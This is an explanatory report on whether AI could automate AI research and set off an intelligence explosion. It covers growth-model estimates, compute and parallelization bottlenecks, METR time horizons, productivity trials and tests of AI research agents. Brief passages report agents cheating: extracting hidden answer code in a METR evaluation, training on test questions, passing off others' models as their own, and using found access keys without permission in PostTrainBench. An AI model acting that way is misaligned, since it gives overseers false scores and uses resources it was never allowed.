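The adjustments matter as much as the data, and they are judgements rather than measurements. Eth and Davidson also accepted that r must eventually fall, because there is a limit to what any fixed set of chips can do. But they saw no reason to think that limit lies just above the level of the first systems that can automate AI research. They pointed out that humans are probably the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible.

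Later in 2025, Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured effort by counting papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, and again used a single average rate of progress for each field. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models was the highest, and they put 90% probability on a value between 1.07 and 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

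The language-model interval is the best evidence so far that r is above 1, since it lies entirely above that threshold and concerns the kind of system that companies are trying to automate. But the result did not hold when Ho and Whitfill measured research effort differently, using OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. If compute makes up two thirds of research input, as they estimate, these figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

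### What might be wrong with the estimates

All these estimates come from years in which researchers had more and more compute. Some of the progress attributed to their ideas may have come from the extra chips, which would make the estimates of r too high. The transformer, the design behind most language models, gives large gains when developers train with a lot of compute but fairly small gains when they use little. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might have gained much less from inventing it.

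Ho and Whitfill tried a simple correction for this. If compute makes up two thirds of research input and only labour grows after automation, only a third of the input responds to better software. Dividing their estimates by three puts all of them below 1. However, the correction assumes a particular trade-off between labour and compute, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got conflicting results when they measured that trade-off at four AI companies.

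The measures of labour could bias r in either direction. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network. That idea owes a lot to computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the people who worked on it there. Such omissions don't bias r if the missing group grows as fast as the rest, because r depends only on growth rates. But staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so counting only companies overstates the growth in effort and makes r too low. Leaving out a neighbouring field that grew faster would make r too high.

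Measuring effort also poses a more basic problem. When Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the US data that Bloom and colleagues had used, they couldn't show at the usual level of significance that research effort affected productivity at all. They thought anyone who believes that more researchers drove US productivity needs other reasons for it. Dividing one growth rate by another means little if the chosen measure of effort isn't what drove the progress.

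Another difficulty is that the step from better software to more labour works exactly when A measures how efficiently a company can run its AI systems, but the estimates for AI mostly measure how efficiently it can train them. A company that can train more efficiently will usually train a more capable model, which gives it better researchers rather than more of them. The growth model then requires an exchange rate between the quality and number of researchers. Chan and colleagues call the usual assumption, that the two rise in proportion, "potentially questionable".

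An error here could make the estimate of r too low or too high. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, would probably achieve little. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could, gains in capability are worth more than the model assumes, and the true r is higher. But intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than effective compute, so measuring progress by intelligence would lower r.

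Most of the estimates also leave out improvements made after pre-training, including better post-training and better tools for agents. Omitting this part of what the research produced makes r too low. Ho and Whitfill add that they had to assume a constant rate of software progress, although reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up.

The known corrections are large enough to put r on either side of the threshold. Dividing the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 by three, to allow for compute, gives about 0.5. Multiplying that by four, the largest adjustment Eth and Davidson would make for post-training and new capabilities, gives about 1.9. Ho and Whitfill think more analysis of the existing data won't help much and would rather see experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much software progress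 they make.

### Why the model reaches infinity

The doubling times in Chan and colleagues' calculation add up to a finite total, as in Yudkowsky's example of engineers working on ever faster computers. The total is 4.5 months divided by 0.24, or about 19 months. Taken literally, the model implies that software becomes infinitely good about two months after progress reaches ten times today's pace.

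Nobody involved treats this as a forecast. The result follows from assuming that r stays constant as software improves and that any amount of extra labour is useful immediately. Economists have tested the equation on economies that grow by a few percent a year, but research labour might grow by orders of magnitude within a few years during an intelligence explosion. With enough researchers, the equation allows unlimited progress in five minutes. In reality, experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra research can help, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

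The speed-up also depends on how far software can improve before it reaches the limits of the chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that, after full automation, software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching them. That is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent growth rate of effective compute, about tenfold a year. With the exponents that Chan and colleagues use, progress becomes ten times faster after about a 370-fold improvement in software, well before even the lowest of these limits. With those in *GATE*, it would take an improvement of about three trillion times, and software might reach its limits first. Progress would then still accelerate, as expected with an r above 1, but it would never become ten times faster.

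## 2025–2026: The dispute over what would slow the feedback

If AI systems could do expert research at today's running costs, research labour would become plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of tests, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. The low end of the estimate is 2 million, still far more than the thousands the leading companies employ.

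The growth model assumes that all this labour would be useful at once. But research also needs time, training data, chips for experiments and perhaps some work that only people can do. A shortage of any of these could weaken the feedback, and since 2025 researchers have tried to work out how much.

### Compute for experiments

Suppose a company's research depends equally on labour and compute, and its labour grows 100-fold while its stock of chips stays the same. The increase in research then depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and the scarce one eventually limits total research. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a lack of chips.

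| Elasticity of substitution | Research with 100 times the labour | Research with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a million times the labour only doubles the amount of research.

Whitfill and Wu tried to use prices to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute in AI research. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by raising compute per employee more than proportionally, that would suggest they could substitute one for the other. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they got an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

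They then repeated the calculation, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that one such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each computation became cheaper. This time the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean perfect complements.

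So the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with frontier training runs. If they don't, the feedback depends on r, as in the growth model. If they do, better algorithms can't relieve the shortage of compute for experiments, because they raise the effective compute for experiments and for the frontier run equally, so the company can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. Software progress would then accelerate only if it would also have accelerated with a fixed team of humans, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

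A company could work around the limit by learning more from small experiments. If it can predict a large model's behaviour from a run a thousandth of the size, it can do a thousand times as many runs with the same compute. But this is a one-time gain unless the predictions keep improving. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, though other small experiments may show little about what works at the frontier.

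*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds that because researchers' compute kept growing, they have had little reason to look for algorithms that do well in small runs. AI systems working with a fixed stock of chips might look for such algorithms and find them.

The data can't settle the dispute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did. The first estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

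### Tasks that resist automation

Amdahl's law, from computer design, describes how the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the whole. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 95 days of the work instantaneous. The other five days remain, so the project goes at most 20 times faster. If AI does its share ten times faster rather than instantly, the project takes 14.5 days, which is about seven times faster.

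The law also applies to what the research produces. If two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, the run still needs at least half the compute it did before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others, which they think could cause "growth spurts" that stall when the parts that improved less start to dominate.

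But Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Researchers might make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another, for example by running many automated trials instead of having an expert choose one. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones therefore treats the strength of bottlenecks as a separate quantity, alongside the share of tasks that AI performs and how productive it is at them.

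*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a formula for the most research that a fixed human staff could support with unlimited AI labour. When AI can do 95% of the tasks and no task can replace another, the limit is 20-fold, the same as under Amdahl's law. If tasks can partly replace one another, with the elasticity of 0.61 used in *GATE*, the limit rises to about 2,000-fold.

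Amdahl's limit also rises as AI takes over more of the work. Going from 95% to 97.5% automation doubles it from 20 to 40. An explosion therefore depends on whether the human share shrinks quickly enough to offset the rising difficulty of new ideas, though it doesn't have to reach zero.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek studied feedback through hardware as well as software. Chan and colleagues report the paper's finding that fast enough automation in both fields could in principle cause an explosion, even though some tasks still hold research back. The paper's framework tracks how progress in each field speeds up the others. Suppose that making either software or hardware 1% better raises the pace of its own improvement by 0.7% and the pace of the other's by 0.4%. Neither field could keep accelerating alone, because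 its pace would rise by a smaller percentage than its level. But if both become 1% better, both improve 1.1% faster, so their growth rates rise. In general, growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects, here 1.1, is above 1.

This result shows only what could happen. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest of the research.

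Tadepalli tried to estimate the speed of automation from existing measurements. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks become the bottleneck, while a company whose AI improves only in capability has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

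To measure capability, he used the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combined this with the lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's tests and calculated that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs a human. After subtracting the part of the trend that came from extra compute, he expressed both kinds of progress as returns to research, with 1 as the threshold:

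| Kind of progress | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both returns were above 1 in 49% of his simulations, though he cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them. If he is right, the tasks that resist automation matter less than how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run.

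The capability estimate assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But AI might be able to do a week of programming before it can make a five-minute judgement about which experiment to trust. The efficiency estimate counts only staff as research input. If compute makes up two thirds of the input, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, the estimate falls from 1.07 to about 0.8. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute that experiments need, so his model can't show whether that need would stop an explosion.

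### Long training runs

Hiring more researchers doesn't shorten a training run that takes months. Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the delay, though nobody knows how much either could reduce it. Developers can keep improving the same model through post-training, and more efficient training would let them reach a given level of capability sooner.

Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the generation time. Progress can be extremely fast even if this time never falls. If each generation takes three months and makes software ten times better, the software is 10,000 times better after a year, having doubled every 27 days on average.

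Ord doubts that the generation time can get close to zero, as infinite progress would require, because the fastest loops change only a small part of the system. An agent can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but if the underlying model stays the same, the gains will probably run out soon. Designing a better pre-training process takes months, and replacing the most advanced chipmaking machines can take decades.

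Ord therefore expects an explosion to go through phases. Progress starts at its human-driven rate and speeds up as automation shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, progress might settle into exponential growth at a much higher steady rate, then level off as AI approaches some limit. Even a tenfold speedup with no further acceleration would produce a decade of progress each year, which Ord thinks could be dangerously fast.

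### How many researchers can work at once

Time also limits how much a larger workforce can help. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models omit this limit, even though they account for some duplicated work.

Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator would let them run more of the tests at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and says useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and combining their work.

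Part of the limit on the speed of AI research comes from computations that have to wait for earlier ones. With more chips, a company can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish each one sooner. The rest of the limit comes from coordination, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results.

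The effect on the feedback depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth in research labour, the usual growth model still holds. If it improves more slowly than research labour grows, but faster than AI technology, an explosion happens later. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which of these is most likely.

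New copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs, without the years of training that a human researcher needs. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, but not to remove the limit on that number. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

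An early test by METR fits the idea that the returns run out. Cunningham and colleagues report that when METR gave agents more money to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found cheap improvements at first but made little progress beyond a few thousand dollars per run. Returns fell much more slowly for people. But the agents' curve came from a single run, and better models or coordination might move the plateau.

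### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who used to lead post-training for the Olmo language models at the Allen Institute for AI, expects losses of this kind throughout the process. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that AI will become central to building AI but thinks friction will keep increasing, so progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

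One reason is complexity. Agents are already good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a lower error doesn't guarantee a more useful model. The best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of good post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at anything else. He compares today's hopes with those for AutoML, which tried to automate the design of AI models when he was a doctoral student but didn't change his job.

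Lambert also doubts that companies can direct thousands of agents at one problem. A researcher gains a lot by using three or four agents. Some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day, and he expects AI managers to run into the same difficulty. He expects people to still argue over who gets the compute, but considers this a small obstacle.

Lambert argues more from experience than from measurement. Training has been getting more complex for years, so the historical estimates of r already include some of the difficulty he describes, and counting it again would exaggerate it. His point about coordination adds more, because the estimates come from a period when no company had millions of researchers. His example of a person running out of tasks is weaker evidence about AI managers, which could read every agent's results and would not get tired.

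### Data and checkable answers

Chan and colleagues cite projections that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful example answers once the models outperform them.

In mathematics and programming, developers partly avoid the shortage of human data by training models on checked solutions that the models generated. AI research has some of the same advantages, since an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. In biology, the feedback may have to come from slow and expensive laboratory work. The shortage may therefore slow AI research less than it slows many of the fields where people hope to use AI.

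Cunningham and colleagues build this possibility into their model by separating the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The feedback depends only on the narrow ones, so AI could keep getting better at optimizing software while improving much more slowly at work that is hard to grade. They add that the gains could spread if, for example, a narrow system discovered how to make AI learn from far fewer examples.

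The division isn't exact, because AI research also includes work that is hard to grade. If the most valuable part is choosing a new direction that takes a year to evaluate, fast checks on small changes won't teach a model to do it. It is also unclear how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one researcher's argument that most progress in algorithms was really progress in data. Some of that progress, such as better filtering of internet text, looks like a one-time gain, but AI systems might be able to automate producing material for post-training.

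### How close current systems are

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure the strength of the whole feedback loop. They asked when AI would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each step is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates if the product of three numbers is above 1:

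Return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research, r, is defined with both compute and staff as inputs. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points, based on how scores have risen with training compute. If the return is 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort for progress to keep its pace. That is about 15% more research effort per point, compounded continuously, and a larger increase per point would make progress accelerate.

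Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence of how much a point adds, so they made a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its programming agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold, which would have required a nearly 12-fold gain.

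The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from a survey of the company's own staff. It also describes people's productivity, but research also needs chips, so the effect on total research effort would be smaller. Both problems suggest that the feedback was even weaker than 9%. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that each point now adds more than it used to. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

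The threshold is uncertain because estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, depending on model scale and which improvements researchers count. If the rate were 10-fold and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and the 9% estimate would already exceed it. At 2.5-fold, the threshold would be about 18%.

The calculation also leaves out revenue. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next models more capable. This loop could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone, although it would be slower because chips and data centres take time to build.

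AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues would also like a randomized trial of how much more research people get done with a more capable model. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so on their central figures Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

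## 2024–2026: Tests of AI systems as AI researchers

The models of the feedback loop require an estimate of how much AI research AI systems can already do, and researchers have been testing this directly since 2024. In November 2024, Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published *RE-Bench*, which gave AI agents and human experts the same seven problems in research engineering. One was to make a piece of code run faster on a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computation. Another was to use small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger training run. The 61 experts made a total of 71 eight-hour attempts.

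With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts gained much more from extra time. They were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored about twice as high as the agents with 32 hours. The 32-hour figure comes from taking the best of several shorter attempts, so nobody worked on one problem for that long. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, and one produced GPU code that beat every expert's.

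The test used 2024 models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its scores are out of date, but its design is still typical of later tests. Each problem had a clear score and fitted into a working day, and someone other than the model had already decided that it was worth solving.

### How METR computes a time horizon

A score on seven problems is hard to compare with anything else, so METR looked for a unit people would understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed human working time and called the resulting measure the time horizon.

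To compute it, METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. One way to write the curve is:

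P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and b describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. If h is one hour and b is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. An agent does not necessarily have a 50% chance of success on each task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

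| Published | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new, harder tasks | Up to 27 hours |

METR had to keep changing its test as AI systems improved. Its January 2026 update increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The update also lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to the 131 that Tadepalli used. Soon there were again too few long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about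 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too conservative. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November figure comes from a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months would mean a doubling about every 4.2 months, which is close to their estimate, although the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different tasks.

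### Noisy estimates and tidy tasks

The growth rate of time horizons is much better established than their length in hours. In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR says the limited set of tasks alone often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%. METR also thinks that correcting errors in its estimates of how long the tasks take people might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

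When METR estimates how long a task takes people, it averages only the successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failures raises AI systems' time horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because changing all the horizons by the same proportion doesn't affect their growth rate. Whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks remains untested. If they did, METR would have underestimated the length of those tasks in particular, which could change the trend.

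Equal multiples of task length may also not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI systems. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early rise thus required little improvement in ability, but this doesn't explain the growth since March 2025, when the best horizon was already above 30 minutes.

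In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

The more serious criticism is that the tasks are unlike real work. They are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can grade. The people METR times are also new to each task, so METR compares them with a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who knew the project well might need far less time. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests on it. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's measurements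 of in-house work give far shorter horizons than extrapolations of METR's measurements do.

A horizon of 27 hours is good evidence that agents can complete long, well-specified technical tasks, but it doesn't mean they could take over 27 hours of a researcher's week.

### Savings in Google's own systems

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in May 2025, works on code that Google uses, so it avoids the problem of artificial tasks. People supply a starting program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini models generate changes, the scoring program runs each new version, and the system keeps those that score well as material for the next round.

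AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also made a central operation in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the whole training process by 1%. Because AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to propose its changes, this was a real but very small case of an AI system speeding up the making of its successor.

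A 1% gain is small compared with the pace of the field. Genewein and colleagues estimate that training efficiency improves about threefold a year, and at that rate it improves by 1% in a little over three days. The saving in engineers' time may matter more, because work on such operations that had taken experts weeks took days of automated experiments. But people still chose the operation and wrote the test that defined an improvement, and AlphaEvolve can't be used on a problem until someone has written such a test.

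### Developers who thought they were faster

A company cares more about how much more its staff get done with an agent than about what the agent can do alone. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR tested how AI affects productivity in a randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The trial's 16 developers had worked on large, established software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use.

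The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The result applies to developers who knew their code so well that an assistant had little to teach them, working on projects with high standards and using the tools of early 2025. The gap between what they believed and what the trial measured has wider relevance, because so many other figures for AI's effect on research come from asking people. One is the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate the strength of the feedback loop. Nobody knows whether that figure is wrong by as much, but the trial shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their work.

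METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so AI may have had no effect in either group.

METR thought these figures probably understated the gain, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others left out tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand, which are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that the data were too weak to show how much. It began to redesign the study.

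### Automating post-training

Writing software is only part of AI research. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests post-training, a step specific to the field. An agent receives a small language model that has only been pre-trained, a benchmark to improve on, a single GPU and ten hours. It has to find or make the training data, choose a method, run the training and deal with whatever goes wrong. The full test pairs four small models with seven benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and health questions.

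In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained. The developers had far more than the agent's ten hours and one GPU, but they were building a model for general use, while the agent could train for a single test. Agents sometimes beat the developers on a narrow target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small models to score 89% on a benchmark for using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

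Some agents cheated here too, by training on the test questions or by downloading a model that someone had already post-trained and submitting it as their own. Some found access keys for paid AI services and used them without permission to generate data. If an automated researcher did this at a company, it would produce a model that was worse than its score suggested, and the people relying on it might not notice until later.

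The March scores are already out of date. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system built for this kind of work and compares it with agents running newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Better scores would show that agents are improving at post-training small models towards a known target. They would be weaker evidence of progress on the last few per cent of quality in a large model, where Lambert thinks most of the difficulty lies.

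### A machine-written paper passes peer review

Also in March 2026, *Nature* published *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, in which Chris Lu, Cong Lu and colleagues describe the AI Scientist. This pipeline proposes ideas, searches the literature, writes and runs experiments, follows up the promising ones, and writes a paper about the results. A separate automated reviewer then grades the paper.

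In 2025, with the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result about a training method, scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

This showed that a system could take a project from idea to finished paper at a standard some reviewers accept. The standard was modest, since the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, and the team judged that none of the three papers would have got into the main conference. People also chose which papers to submit.

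Peer review is a noisy measure of a paper's quality. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite experiments at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Because papers can be generated cheaply, a developer can also submit many and report only the successes.

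### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues wanted an open-ended test with better judges. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result like a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first paper's question is whether developers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing its weights. The second paper's question is how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data receives new data that differ from the old in a way that makes its predictions worse. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional money for GPUs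 and full internet access.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality got a 2 and the paper on tables got a 1. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators had estimated the chance that an agent would get at least a weak accept, and their median estimate was 30%.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, though most of the collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Their first ideas were also good, and resembled the ones the authors had started with.

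The agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them too soon when difficulties first arose. In the project on tables, the agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. Instead of trying a new one, it wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model could not provide a useful alarm. One of the human authors called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. In the personality project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

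The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and over about fifteen rounds their own review agent never recommended acceptance. It found many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but listed them among lots of minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments or start again. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also ignored the page limit, and NeurIPS could have rejected the papers unread for that alone.

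Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, in case their setup was at fault. This agent found a more realistic dataset, but it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days and again failed to make a new contribution. The researchers disagree about whether the underlying weakness is a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to get locked into a belief.

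Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is not imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents had days, compared with the authors' months, and had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities on frontier AI research. But the reviewers mostly criticized bad choices, and since the agents left budget unspent, it is doubtful that more resources would have fixed those.

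### Doing the work and choosing it

The tests conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different parts of research. Agents are now very strong when someone has specified the problem and a program can score the answer. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimization tasks. Results are much weaker when the agent has to decide which problem matters, what evidence would settle it, or when to abandon an approach.

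METR has begun to measure this second kind of work as well. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Still, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, while those of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". METR can't yet put a reliable doubling time on this improvement, since people have to judge each answer and often disagree.

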